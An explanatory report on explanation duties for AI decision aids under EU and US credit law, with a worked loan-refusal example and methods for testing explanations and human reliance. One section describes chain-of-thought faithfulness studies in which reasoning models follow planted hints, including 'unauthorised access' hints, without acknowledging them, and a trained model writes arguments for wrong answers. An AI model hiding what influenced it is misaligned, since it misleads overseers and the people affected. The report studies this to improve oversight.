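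The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, set the later dates and took effect on 27 July 2026. Articles 13 and 14 were due to apply from August 2026, but the standards companies need for compliance and many of the national authorities were late. For high-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028.

The Omnibus postponed only the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so it appears to keep the general start date of 2 August 2026. But an applicant may find it hard to use before December 2027, because the postponed sections include the rules that classify a system as high-risk. The amended Article 111 also exempts high-risk systems already in use on the postponed date, unless their design later changes significantly. (Systems for public authorities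 must comply by August 2030 in any case.) A lender could argue on either ground that it owes no explanation under Article 86 for its existing credit model. An applicant could reply that the legislators can't have intended a right that applies to almost nothing.

Article 86 covers decisions that a person makes based on a system's output, and the GDPR often doesn't cover these decisions. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. Like the GDPR right, it helps someone after the decision.

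### American notices of refusal

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender that refuses credit to state its specific reasons or tell the applicant she can request them. The lender normally has 30 days from receiving a complete application. It can't simply say she failed to meet its internal standards or scored too low. The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires employers, landlords, insurers and others to notify anyone they act against because of a consumer report.

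CDIA, a trade association for credit-reporting companies, notes that the official commentary on Regulation B requires lenders to give the actual reasons for a refusal, even when the applicant may not see how those reasons relate to creditworthiness. The commentary's example is the age of a car. If a model refused someone mainly because she drives an old car, the lender has to tell her so, even if a low income would sound more reasonable.

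The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, applied these rules to machine learning in two circulars. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the bureau took the position that lenders using complex algorithms must still give specific reasons, even when the model makes those reasons hard to identify. In *Circular 2023-03* (2023), it added that ticking a reason on the official sample form is enough only if the reason is specific and was a principal one. Mogilnicki and Stein (2023), in *CFPB Circular On AI Credit Denials At Odds With Existing Law*, objected that the second circular contradicted existing law and created uncertainty instead of resolving it.

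The bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, as the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* records. This removed the regulator's interpretation but left the statute and the regulation in place. A lender with a complex model still owes applicants specific and accurate reasons. It is now less clear how much detail the lender must add when a phrase on the sample form only roughly matches the actual reason.

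### A refusal explained to the applicant

In an invented example, a woman applies to a European lender for a €12,000 loan. A model trained on past loans estimates a 14% chance that she will default, and the lender's limit is 10%. The income in her file, €1,900 a month, comes from a 14-month-old tax statement. She has since moved from part-time to full-time work and now earns €2,600 a month. If only her income were updated, the model would estimate a 7% chance of default.

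Suppose the lender's staff approve nearly everything the model recommends, so that the GDPR's rules on automated decisions apply. The lender refuses the loan. The applicant asks why and receives this answer:

> We refused your application after an automated assessment of your income (€1,900 a month), your existing debt payments (€480 a month) and your repayment record. The main reason was that your income was too low for the amount you requested. If your income had been at least €2,200 a month and everything else had been the same, the assessment would have been favourable. You can correct your data, give us your view, contest the decision and ask a member of staff to review it.

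This notice is good because it shows the applicant which data the system used and what would have changed the result. She sees immediately that the income is wrong, sends her latest payslips and asks for a review.

An American lender might instead tick "income insufficient for amount of credit requested" on the sample form. If that was the main reason, the notice is probably adequate. But the applicant may assume that the lender used her current salary and conclude that €2,600 is too little. She would then see no reason to object, and might never learn that the lender used an old figure.

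### The same loan before the decision

Now suppose a loan officer has a real say in the decision and has met the applicant. The model makes the same recommendation, and the officer sees this screen:

| Line on the screen | What it shows |
|---|---|
| Recommendation | Refuse (estimated default risk 14%, limit 10%) |
| Fact that most affects the result | Income of €1,900 a month |
| Source | Tax statement, 14 months old, with a link |
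| What would reverse the advice | Income of at least €2,200 |
| Question | Do you know of any change in the applicant's work or pay? |
| Next step | Request documents, enter a new figure or decide now |

The officer remembers the applicant mentioning her new hours and asks for payslips. They show €2,600, so the officer enters that figure. The estimate falls to 7% and the lender approves the loan, which avoids a refusal, a complaint and a review.

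The screen helps the officer check an input and use private knowledge. It can't establish that the applicant will repay, because nobody can know that yet. Feature weights would have helped less, since a large weight beside "income" shows that income mattered but not that the figure was old. In a lending study by Green and Chen, which Fok and Weld list, feature weights did not lead to complementary performance.

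### Why the notice and the screen can't trade places

If the officer saw the notice in place of the screen, they would probably miss the error. The notice gives the income but not its source or date. An officer who checks the €1,900 against the file will find that it matches, because the figure came from the file. Someone who happened to remember the applicant's new hours might still object, but the notice includes nothing that would prompt an officer to check them. It also gives only reasons for refusing, and the experiments described earlier suggest that such reasons can make people more willing to follow bad advice.

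The screen would mislead the applicant in a different way, because it explains the model's advice, and the officer may have decided on other grounds. Suppose the officer sees the payslips but refuses anyway, because the full-time job began only three months ago. The applicant would conclude from a copy of the screen that she needed an income of €2,200, which she already has, when the true reason is how long she has been in the job. Under the commentary on Regulation B, a lender that uses both a scoring model and human judgement must take its reasons from the part of the process that the applicant failed.

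A loan officer's screen may also leave out a principal reason because the officer can't act on it, or show similar past borrowers whose data the applicant has no right to see. It doesn't explain how the applicant can contest the decision.

The lender can still produce both texts from one record. It would hold each input with its source and date, the model's version and advice, any change the officer made, and the reason for the final decision. The officer's screen would use the inputs and the advice, and the notice would use the final reason and the data behind it. An authority could inspect the whole record. If the officer's reason differed from the model's, the lender would see this before sending a notice with the wrong reason.

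### Adequate for the law and useless for deciding

A compliance explanation can be true, specific and faithful without helping the officer judge the advice. Suppose the notice gives "income too low" as the main reason in 60% of correct refusals and 60% of incorrect ones. That reason meets the legal requirement because it was the main one, but by the formula for flaws given earlier, it doesn't change the odds that a refusal is correct.

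The law often doesn't require the useful detail. A notice can name a factor without giving its value, or give the value without its date. A provider can comply with Article 13 by supplying a long manual that reports the model's accuracy and known limitations. A careful officer could learn from the manual that the model is unreliable for people who have recently changed jobs, but not that this applicant is one of them.

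Lawyers also have reasons to prefer standard wording. If a lender uses the same 20 phrases for every refusal, its lawyers can review each phrase once and an authority can compare notices across thousands of applicants. But an officer who reads the same 20 phrases all day will probably stop reading them. Standard wording also removes the details that would help the officer catch an error, such as a date that is unusually old for that kind of document.

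Whether an explanation is formally adequate also depends on who judges it. In CK's case, the Vienna authority accepted an explanation that seemed to contradict the refusal it was supposed to explain. The text described equal weights and a good score, so a loan officer reading it would have had even less idea why the model advised refusal.

### Where the law does aim at better decisions

Article 14 of the AI Act is the closest that these rules come to the purpose of a decision aid. A high-risk system must have an interface that lets people oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversee it must be able to:

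- understand what the system can and can't do
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly, with whatever tools are available
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system or stop it

The officer's screen supports several of these by showing the fact that most affects the output, linking to the source and offering alternatives to accepting the advice. A screen with a fluent paragraph in favour of refusal and an "override" button could also appear to satisfy the list. But if officers who see that paragraph accept more wrong refusals, the lender would struggle to argue that its officers oversee the model effectively.

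Awareness is the weakest of these requirements. A lender can give a one-hour course on automation bias and have staff sign that they attended. But the hiring experiment by Chen, Gao and Liang showed that knowing about a model's limits doesn't necessarily protect people from its arguments. A lender that takes Article 14 seriously should therefore also measure whether officers catch errors.

The two purposes also overlap when an applicant uses the GDPR's right to human intervention. Once she contests the refusal, the member of staff who reviews it needs the same help as the first officer. The notice has prompted her to supply her private knowledge, which the model's explanation couldn't do by itself. A reviewer who sees only the original notice may repeat the original decision, so they should see the old income beside the new payslips, and what the model recommends with each.

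### Do duties to explain make decisions worse?

Khanna and colleagues argue that a general duty to explain AI advice reduces accuracy, because explanations also make wrong advice more convincing. In their view, Article 13 and rules for medical AI in the United States and China rest on the mistaken premise that people decide better when they understand a recommendation. They would permit the selective explanations described earlier, but propose that regulators require randomised trials of an aid's effect and not mandate any particular form of explanation.

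To show the cost, they assume 500 million AI-assisted diagnoses a year and $11,000 per diagnostic error. They value explaining everything at $1.82 billion a year and explaining only to less competent physicians at $2.59 billion. These amounts don't follow from the stated assumptions. An improvement of 3.3 percentage points on 500 million diagnoses would avoid 16.5 million errors, worth about $180 billion, a hundred times the $1.82 billion figure. The ranking of the policies is doubtful too, because it relies on the simulated gains from selective display, which shrink when averaged over all decisions.

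The experiment doesn't show that a universal duty to explain lowers average accuracy either, since explaining everything raised accuracy compared with explaining nothing. The argument against such a duty is stronger when the model is often wrong, or in the difficult cases where an organisation most needs independent judgement. The study by Jain and colleagues suggests that requiring every aid to show its reasons to the person deciding could do real harm in those cases.

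Someone who defends the existing duties could reply that many of them serve a different purpose. The GDPR and American credit law require explanations so that the person affected can understand a decision and respond to it. An applicant who learns that the lender used an old income has been treated better than one who learns nothing, even if explanations don't improve officers' average accuracy. These duties also don't require the lender to show the officer the text it sends to the applicant. A lender that worries about the text persuading the officer can write it after the decision and not show it to the officer.

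Khanna and colleagues also read more into Article 13 than it plainly contains. Deployers must be able to interpret the output and use it appropriately, but the article doesn't expressly require a rationale for each case. Only "where applicable" must the instructions describe the system's ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output, which suggests the legislators expected some high-risk systems to lack that ability. A calibrated confidence score, a clear account of known weaknesses and a link to the source of each input might be enough for many systems. If a paragraph of reasons makes officers follow bad advice, leaving it out may be the better way to ensure appropriate use.

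This reply has limits, because a provider can't know in advance how authorities will read "interpret". They may decide that, for some systems, nobody can interpret an output without reasons specific to the case. A cautious provider may therefore add a written rationale to every recommendation, since an inspector can more easily notice a missing explanation than a persuasive one. The law could thus lead to the universal explanations that Khanna and colleagues fear without strictly requiring them.

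Contesting a decision can also correct errors, but only some of them. People who are refused a loan have a reason to object, while someone who wrongly receives one is unlikely to complain until they can't keep up with the payments. American notices go out only after an adverse decision, and Article 86 of the AI Act covers only decisions that the affected person considers harmful. A lender that relied on complaints to find its model's mistakes would hear about good borrowers it had turned away but almost nothing about bad loans it was about to make. To catch those loans, it needs an officer who can check the model's advice before the decision is made.

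The proposal for randomised trials fits Article 14 best, because a trial can show whether officers who use a given screen catch more errors, which is close to what the article means by effective oversight. A trial would be a poor substitute for the notice to a refused applicant, who can't learn from a good average result which income the lender used.

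## Tests that can be run before a trial with real decisions

A trial that measures whether explanations help loan officers catch more errors takes a lot of staff time, so a team will want to drop weak explanations beforehand. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sorts the possible tests into three levels.

| Level | Who takes part | What happens | When it fits |
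|---|---|---|---|
| Functionally grounded | Nobody | A program computes a score, such as how few items the explanation lists | Experiments with people have already validated what the score measures, the method is immature, or testing on people would be unethical |
| Human-grounded | Often lay people | They do a simplified task, such as choosing the better of two explanations or predicting the model's output | The team wants to test a general quality, such as what people can grasp in a hurry |
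| Application-grounded | The people who would use the aid | They do the real task or part of it | The team has a particular use in mind |

The value of a score computed without people depends on the evidence that it matters to them. For example, a team that prefers short explanations assumes that someone has shown short ones to be more useful. Doshi-Velez and Kim list the choice of such scores as an open problem. For tests on the real task, they recommend comparing the program's explanations with ones that people have written.

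### Deleting the inputs that supposedly mattered

If an explanation says certain inputs drove a recommendation, removing them should change the model's output. In a hypothetical example, two models each give a patient an 85% chance of flu, and both explanations list sneezing and headache as the reasons.

| What the model receives | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| The whole record | 85% | 85% |
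| Everything except sneezing and headache | 35% | 80% |
| Only sneezing and headache | 75% | 30% |
| Everything except the patient's identification number | 84% | 40% |

Removing the two symptoms lowers model A's output by 50 points, and keeping only those symptoms lowers it by 10, so the list is a fairly faithful account of model A. Model B hardly responds to the symptoms and relies mostly on the identification number. A doctor couldn't tell the two lists apart. The team finds out about the number only if it also removes items the explanation didn't mention.

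Testing an explanation by deleting inputs can mislead in several ways. A record with a gap may be unlike anything the model learned from, so the model's output may change because of the gap itself. Replacing "headache" with "no headache" avoids this, but the result depends on the replacement. If the record contains both "fever" and a temperature of 39°C, removing only one may barely change the output because the other remains. Explanation methods that themselves delete inputs, such as some that Sun describes, have an advantage because the test largely repeats what they do.

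The team can test a written rationale by changing the fact it relies on and running the model again. For example, if the main reason given for refusing a loan is the applicant's income of €1,900, raising the income to €2,600 should lower the estimated risk considerably. If it doesn't, the rationale describes the model incorrectly.

### Planting a hint in the question

Deleting inputs doesn't show whether a reasoning trace mentions what swayed the model. To test that, researchers plant an influence of their own:

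1. They ask a question and record the model's answer.
2. They ask it again with a hint that points to a different answer, such as "a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C".
3. They keep only the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer.
4. They count how many of those traces acknowledge the hint.

The result is a rate:

acknowledgement rate = switched answers whose trace acknowledges the hint ÷ all switched answers.

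In April 2025, Anthropic reported such a test on two reasoning models that newer ones have since replaced. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. When the hint was a statement that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. On average, the traces that left out the hint were substantially longer than the ones that mentioned it.

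When Anthropic trained a model to make more use of its trace on difficult maths and coding problems, the model acknowledged using hints more often, but the rate levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. Anthropic also rewarded a model for choosing wrong answers that hints pointed to. It learned to do so in over 99% of cases, but in most of the test scenarios it mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time, and it often wrote an argument for the wrong answer instead. Anthropic cautions that these were contrived multiple-choice quizzes that the models could answer without a trace. On harder problems, a model may have to write down the reasoning it uses.

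The newest results are higher but harder to interpret. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight (downloadable) reasoning models on 498 multiple-choice questions with six kinds of hint. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 of 35,856 attempts. Young used two methods to judge whether each trace acknowledged the hint. One was the language model Claude Sonnet 4, and the other was a program that searched for keywords and passed unclear cases to three other language models.

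| Model | Rate according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Rate according to keywords and three models |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 97.6% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 81.0% | 71.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 94.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 98.9% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 37.1% |
| All 12 models | 69.7% | 82.6% |

Qwen3.5-27B ranks seventh of the twelve models under one judge and first under the other. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in Anthropic's test and 74.8% in this one. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a looser standard for what counts as acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. An acknowledgement rate therefore means little without the wording of the hint and the judge's instructions, and a team can't treat a published rate as a property of the model it plans to use.

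How often the models acknowledged a hint also depended on the kind of hint. According to Claude Sonnet 4, they acknowledged 79.4% of the hints that claimed unauthorised access, 53.9% of those that cited a professor, and 35.5% of those that said the model had given the same answer before. The two lower rates should worry designers of decision aids most, because real files often contain a senior colleague's opinion or an earlier decision. A lender could run its own version of this test by adding "the branch manager expects a refusal" to some old applications.

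Young also counted keywords separately in the trace and in the final answer that a user normally reads. About 87.5% of the traces mentioned the hint, but about 28.6% of the answers did. For one model, GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. If a decision aid shows only the final answer, the team should test that answer and not the trace.

Some switches to the hinted answer may have nothing to do with the hint. If a question has three wrong options, a model that drops the right answer at random has a one in three chance of picking the hinted one. Its trace then has no influence to acknowledge, but the omission still counts against the model. *CRoS* (2026) reduces the problem by using open-ended questions that the model answers correctly without help, and hints that point to a wrong answer.

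### Whether a trace that omits the hint is unfaithful

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the hint test confuses an unfaithful trace with an incomplete one, because no short text can list everything that influenced a model. They tested three small language models, and at least 80% of the traces were unfaithful by the hint test. They then replaced each of these traces with three dots and asked for the answer again. In many settings the answer changed more than 20% of the time, and in one 60% of the time, so the model had been using what it wrote.

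Zaman and Srivastava also generated many traces for each question. With 16 traces per question, one model had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning the professor at least once. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because even if each trace had only a 10% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance of at least one mention in 16 traces would be 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or 81%. However, extra traces made little difference for hints hidden in metadata or marked with black squares, so the increase isn't automatic.

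The distinction between an unfaithful trace and an incomplete one matters to someone studying how models work, but less to a loan officer. The officer sees one trace, and if it leaves out the branch manager's opinion, which determined the model's advice, they will judge the application on the other reasons.

Even a trace that mentions everything may not show which steps mattered. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measured each step's effect by cutting the trace off after it, letting the model finish 50 times and counting how often it reached the same final answer. In one trace on a geometry problem, two steps began "Alternatively, maybe" and went on to suspect a mistake. The earlier one made no difference, but the later one uncovered a sign error and raised the chance of the final answer from about 52% to 94%. Other language models were asked to judge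 which steps mattered. The better ones beat a simple baseline but fell well short of what the measurements would have allowed. The traces came from small models and the judges were language models, so the results don't show how well a human reader would do.

A reasoning trace can also be an invalid argument for a correct answer. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) notes that researchers rarely test for this directly because no program can check reasoning written in ordinary language.

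### Predicting what the model will do

An explanation may be faithful but too complicated for anyone to use. Simulatability is the degree to which an explanation helps people predict the model's output:

simulatability gain = share of outputs predicted correctly with explanations − share predicted correctly without them.

If people correctly predict 70% of a lending model's recommendations without explanations and 82% with them, the gain is 12 percentage points. In a variant of this test, people say what would have to change in an application for the model to approve it.

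People can predict a good model's outputs without understanding the model, by solving each case themselves. If the model is right on 90% of applications, a person who always gives the right answer also predicts 90% of its outputs. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) therefore recommend including more of the model's errors in the test than would occur naturally. When half the test cases are errors, the same person predicts only 50% of the outputs.

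Explanations can also leak the answer. If the text beside an application says "the income is too low for this amount", a reader will predict a refusal without learning anything about the model. In 2020, Hase and colleagues proposed correcting for this by separating the explanations that let a reader guess the output from those that did not, then averaging the two groups' gains in accuracy. Suppose 80 of 100 explanations leak. Without explanations, people correctly predict 60% of outputs in both groups. With them, people correctly predict 95% in the leaking group and 62% in the other. The raw gain is 28.4 points, but the average of the two groups' gains is 18.5. The two-point gain in the group without leaks is the most informative figure.

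A team can instead show explanations only during practice and then have people predict new cases without them. The explanations can still leak information, though. Poché and colleagues replaced category names with labels such as "Class_0" so that readers would have to learn from the explanations. They then added a worthless explanation that only linked "Class_0" to "surgeon", and it outscored every real method they tested because it revealed what the label stood for.

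Predicting a model's output is also different from knowing when that output is wrong. An officer who has learned that the model refuses everyone with a new job can use this to catch its mistakes only if they also know which new jobs are secure.

### Ratings and agreement with experts

The easiest tests with people ask for their opinion of the explanation, or compare it with what a specialist would say.

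| Measure | What it captures | How a persuasive but wrong explanation scores well |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility rating | Whether the reasons convince people | Good reasons can exist for a wrong answer |
| Agreement with expert rationales | Whether the explanation marks the same evidence that specialists marked | The same evidence can fit both a right and a wrong answer |
| Satisfaction questionnaire | Whether people find the explanation clear and useful | Fluent text is easy to read even when it is false |
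| Trust questionnaire | Whether people say they would rely on the system | It raises trust in bad advice too |

A program can compute how closely an explanation agrees with experts, so this test looks the most objective. If a specialist marks four words in a report and the explanation marks five, including three of the specialist's, they share three of the six different words marked, or 50%. But an explanation can score well even when the diagnosis is wrong, because specialists may mark the same evidence that misled the model, such as the asymmetry of the harmless mole described earlier.

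Trust ratings can favour an explanation that hides a model's fault. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) cites an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which participants trusted a biased model almost ten times as much with misleading explanations as with truthful ones that revealed the bias.

### When the cheap tests and the decisions disagree

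Buçinca and colleagues then tested whether simulatability and ratings predict how well people decide. Their participants looked at 24 photographs of meals. A simulated AI predicted whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of the nutrients on each plate, and it was right 75% of the time. For half of the meals, each participant saw an explanation that showed four plates the AI classed as similar. For the other half, the explanation listed the main ingredients the AI had recognised.

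In one experiment, 183 people did a simulatability task, in which they knew the true fat content and had to predict the AI's answer. In another, 102 people had to judge the fat content themselves. Of these, 18 had no AI, 19 saw only the AI's recommendation, and 65 saw the recommendation with explanations.

| | Similar plates | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| **Predicting the AI** | | |
| Preferred this AI | 62% | 38% |
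| Trust (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Predicted its answer correctly | 64% | 64% |
| Predicted correctly when the explanation was wrong | 40% | 41% |
| **Judging the meal** | | |
| Preferred this AI | 37% | 63% |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Right when the advice was right | 78% | 81% |
| Right when the advice was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People who had to decide preferred the list of ingredients, trusted it more, and more often called it the more helpful explanation, but they caught fewer errors with it. A photograph of sweet potato fries beside a plate of churros probably makes the AI's mistake easier to see than a list of words does. The simulatability task did not reveal this difference, because people predicted the AI equally well with both kinds of explanation.

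Overall accuracy would also have hidden this difference. The advice was right three times out of four, so the averages from the table work out to about 74% with similar plates and 73% with ingredients. People who saw only the recommendation were right 68% of the time, and those with no AI 46%, so explanations helped on average in this experiment.

The study gives stronger evidence that ratings can mislead than that simulatability tasks can. A team that chose by participants' preferences in the prediction task would have picked the explanations that showed similar plates, which turned out to be better for catching errors. That choice would have been lucky, because the prediction scores gave no reason for it. The group that saw explanations was small, and each person saw only three wrong recommendations with each kind of explanation. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with nearly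 the same set-up and report the same main results.

They suspect that the tasks differ because people can't predict an AI's answer without studying its explanation, but can judge a meal while ignoring it. A third study, in which 11 people judged meals while thinking aloud, fits this account. Eight of them preferred the similar plates, as people had in the prediction task. Talking about each explanation may have made the participants think harder about it. A team that watches a few colleagues think aloud while using a new screen may therefore see them read it more carefully than people will in normal use.

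Ratings sometimes match performance. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered law school admission questions with different kinds of help. They rated a language model's explanations most favourably and did best with them, getting 72.5% right compared with 48.5% with only the prediction. They recovered from wrong predictions 47.5% of the time with the explanations and 27.5% without. Since ratings agreed with performance in this study but conflicted with it in the other, a team can't tell from ratings alone whether they match performance.

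### Language models in place of human readers

Recruiting people is slow, so some researchers give explanations to a language model and record what it decides. Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, did this with 14 models on adapted versions of five earlier experiments with people. They don't expect a simulated reader to score the same as a person, only to rank the explanations in the same order. This is sure to happen if

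|e₁ − e₂| < |h₁ − h₂|,

where h₁ and h₂ are people's average scores with two explanations and e₁ and e₂ are the simulated readers' errors in estimating them. When the advice about meals was wrong, people scored 63% and 48%, a gap of 15 points. If simulated readers overestimated these scores by 20 and 25 points, they would get 83% and 73%, which is the right order. With errors of 10 and 28 points, they would get 73% and 76% and favour the worse explanation.

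In one of the original experiments, 70 healthcare professionals used one of three sets of explanations to improve a model's training data. Twelve of the 14 language models ranked the three sets in an order that correlated positively with the human ranking, but Kenny and colleagues could rule out a correlation of zero for only five. Half of all possible orders of three items correlate positively with any given order, so agreement on a single experiment is weak evidence. Kenny and colleagues propose using simulated readers to supplement tests with people, not replace them.

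A language model may also ignore the explanation and do the task itself. Poché and colleagues found high agreement with the model under study even when the simulated reader saw only the names of the categories. In one test, one method's explanation linked the category "dentist" to "Scholarship, Ph.D., Professor", and another method's linked it to "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth". The two methods had identical average scores. Explanations mattered more for categories that were hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance.

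Simulated people can be too accurate, which is their most worrying difference from real people when testing a decision aid. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) cites earlier work in which simulated participants were unnaturally accurate, and *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy* (2025) cites a finding that models with stronger reasoning came closer to the theoretical best answer than to what people had done. The team wants to know how often a tired officer will overlook an old tax statement, so a test with simulated officers, which don't get tired, will probably make the explanation look safer than it is.

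Comparisons of real and simulated people outside the study of explanations also give reason for caution. Gröner and Chiou (2026), in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, found that GPT-4o, an older model, couldn't accurately simulate the behaviour of 30 people. *Lost in Simulation* (2026), which recruited people in four countries to test an AI agent, calls simulated users unreliable proxies for real ones. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) argues that simulation must fail in situations too far from a model's training data. A newly designed screen could be such a situation.

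Simulated readers are still useful for testing the study itself. *UnexpectedParrots* generates 50 invented participants, each with a biography, so that researchers can revise an experiment before people take part. This could reveal ambiguous instructions or a question that gives away the answer. *ConSim* (2025), which Poché and colleagues later re-examined, treats simulated users as an approximation that can show which studies with people are worth paying for.

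### What the tests can rule out

| Test | What a bad result counts against | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting or changing inputs | The claim that the listed inputs drove the output | Whether they are good reasons |
| Planting a hint | The claim that the trace mentions whatever swayed the answer | Whether it mentions influences that nobody planted |
| Simulatability | The claim that people learn how the model behaves | Whether they know when it is wrong |
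| Agreement with experts | The claim that the explanation marks the evidence specialists use | Whether that evidence supports this answer |
| Ratings | The hope that people will willingly read it | Whether it informs them or only persuades them |
| Simulated readers | The design of the study or, more weakly, an explanation that ranks last | How people will respond |

A team should run the tests that match what it claims for the explanation. If a screen displays "the model refused because of income", a failed deletion test is enough reason to withdraw that explanation. The same failure matters much less if the screen quotes a payslip that establishes what the applicant earns, because the officer can check the payslip.

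None of these tests can show that officers will reject more wrong recommendations without also rejecting more right ones. That depends on what the officers know about the applicants, how many files are waiting and whether they read the explanation. The tests are inexpensive largely because they leave out those conditions.

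## Measuring whether the explanation improved decisions

A lender can find out whether an explanation helps its officers only by comparing the decisions they make with it and without it. For each case, it needs the officer's first answer, the model's recommendation, the officer's final answer and the right answer. It can then calculate three basic measures:

- team accuracy = right final decisions ÷ all decisions
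- overreliance rate = wrong recommendations accepted ÷ all wrong recommendations
- underreliance rate = right recommendations rejected ÷ all right recommendations

For complementary performance, team accuracy has to be higher than both the officers' accuracy alone and the model's. If there are only two possible answers, such as approve and refuse, the three measures are connected:

team accuracy = a × (1 − underreliance rate) + (1 − a) × (1 − overreliance rate),

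where a is the model's accuracy. A new screen can therefore reduce overreliance and still make decisions worse, if underreliance rises enough.

Neither rate shows whether the advice changed anyone's mind. An officer who had already decided to refuse a loan will accept a recommendation to refuse it without having relied on it. In 2023, Max Schemmer and other researchers proposed two ratios that count only cases where the person and the model first disagreed and one of them was right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* lists them under the names relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. In plainer terms:

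- correct switching = switches to right advice ÷ cases where the person was first wrong and the advice was right
- correct persistence = right answers kept against wrong advice ÷ cases where the person was first right and the advice was wrong

An explanation that informs people should raise at least one of the two ratios, correct switching or correct persistence, without lowering the other. An explanation that only persuades them should raise correct switching and lower correct persistence.

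### An example with 200 cases

Suppose a model is right in 75% of 200 loan cases, officers working alone are right in 70%, and their mistakes are independent. Both are right in 200 × 0.75 × 0.70 = 105 cases, only the model is right in 45, only the officer is right in 35, and both are wrong in 15. Officers keep their answer whenever the model agrees with it. Without an explanation, they switch to the model's answer in 60% of the cases where only the model is right, and keep their own answer in 60% of the cases where only they are right. With an explanation, the first rate rises to 80% and the second falls to 40%.

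| | No explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Both right at first (105 cases) | 105 right | 105 right |
| Only the model right (45 cases) | 27 correct switches | 36 correct switches |
| Only the officer right (35 cases) | 21 corrective overrides | 14 corrective overrides |
| Both wrong (15 cases) | 0 right | 0 right |
| Team accuracy | 76.5% | 77.5% |
| Overreliance rate | 58% | 72% |
| Underreliance rate | 12% | 6% |

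With the explanation, accuracy rose by one percentage point, and the officers outperformed the model in both conditions. But accuracy alone doesn't show whether the explanation was a success, because the officers also made a third fewer corrective overrides, which are the main reason to have a person check the advice.

The same behaviour does harm when the model is worse. If the model is right only 55% of the time, the same ratios give an accuracy of 67.3% without the explanation and 64.3% with it. Both are below the 70% that officers reach alone. Whenever one ratio rises by as much as the other falls,

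change in accuracy = size of the shift × (model's accuracy − person's accuracy).

In the example, the formula gives a gain of one percentage point, 0.20 × (0.75 − 0.70), and a loss of three, 0.20 × (0.55 − 0.70). It holds whether or not the mistakes are independent. A gain of this kind therefore comes entirely from the model being more accurate than the officers.

Officers who always knew whether to trust the model or their own judgment would be right in 185 of the 200 cases, or 92.5%. This ceiling assumes that the officers and the model make mistakes independently, which Campagner and colleagues describe as an idealised baseline. If both were wrong in 30 cases instead of 15, with their separate accuracies unchanged, the ceiling would fall to 85%. The two sets of ratios would then give accuracies of 75% and 76%, and officers without an explanation, at 75%, would only match the model.

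Studies can also report very different figures for the same behaviour because they define overreliance differently. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* gives a formula that divides the number of right answers people gave up for wrong advice by the total number of initial disagreements. In the example without an explanation, that is 14 out of 80, or 17.5%, instead of 58%. Both figures are correct, but comparing them would be meaningless. A trial report should give the number of cases in each row of the table so that readers can calculate whichever rate they need.

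### Sensible decisions with bad results

All these measures judge reliance by whether the advice turned out to be right. Fok and Weld call this outcome-graded reliance. They prefer strategy-graded reliance, which depends on whether the model was more likely than the person to be right. If a person is right 60% of the time and a model 99.999% of the time, accepting the model's answer is sensible even in the one case in 100,000 where it is wrong.

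Outcome-graded reliance can also hide large differences in performance. In the example near the start, Avery and Blake both had near-perfect outcome-graded reliance, but Avery reached 82% and Blake only 55%.

Grading by strategy requires deciding what the person could have known. Fok and Weld consider several possibilities, including the past accuracy of the person and the model, and the kinds of cases the model gets wrong. The recommendation may also be informative. For example, a loan officer who knows that a model almost never approves a bad loan can accept its approvals and examine only its refusals.

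Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that outcome grading can also lead to the wrong remedy. The doctor in the first table, who accepted nine in ten recommendations whether they were right or wrong, made 74 correct decisions in 100, while the model alone made 80. Of the doctor's 26 mistakes, 18 came from accepting wrong advice and 8 from rejecting right advice, so outcome grading would identify overreliance as the main problem. Yet the doctor would have done better by accepting every recommendation, and telling them to be more sceptical would probably have led to more mistakes.

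Grading strategies is harder in practice than counting outcomes because nobody observes the chance that a model is right about a particular applicant. An analyst has to estimate it from similar cases, and the estimate depends on which cases count as similar.

### Comparing people with an ideal user

Guo, Wu and colleagues grade strategies by comparing people with a hypothetical ideal user. This user sees the same case, the person's first answer and the model's advice, knows how often the person and the model have each been right in such cases, and always follows the one more likely to be right. The baseline is the accuracy of the person or the model alone, whichever is higher. The gap between the baseline and the ideal user's accuracy is the most that anyone could gain by choosing between the two answers case by case.

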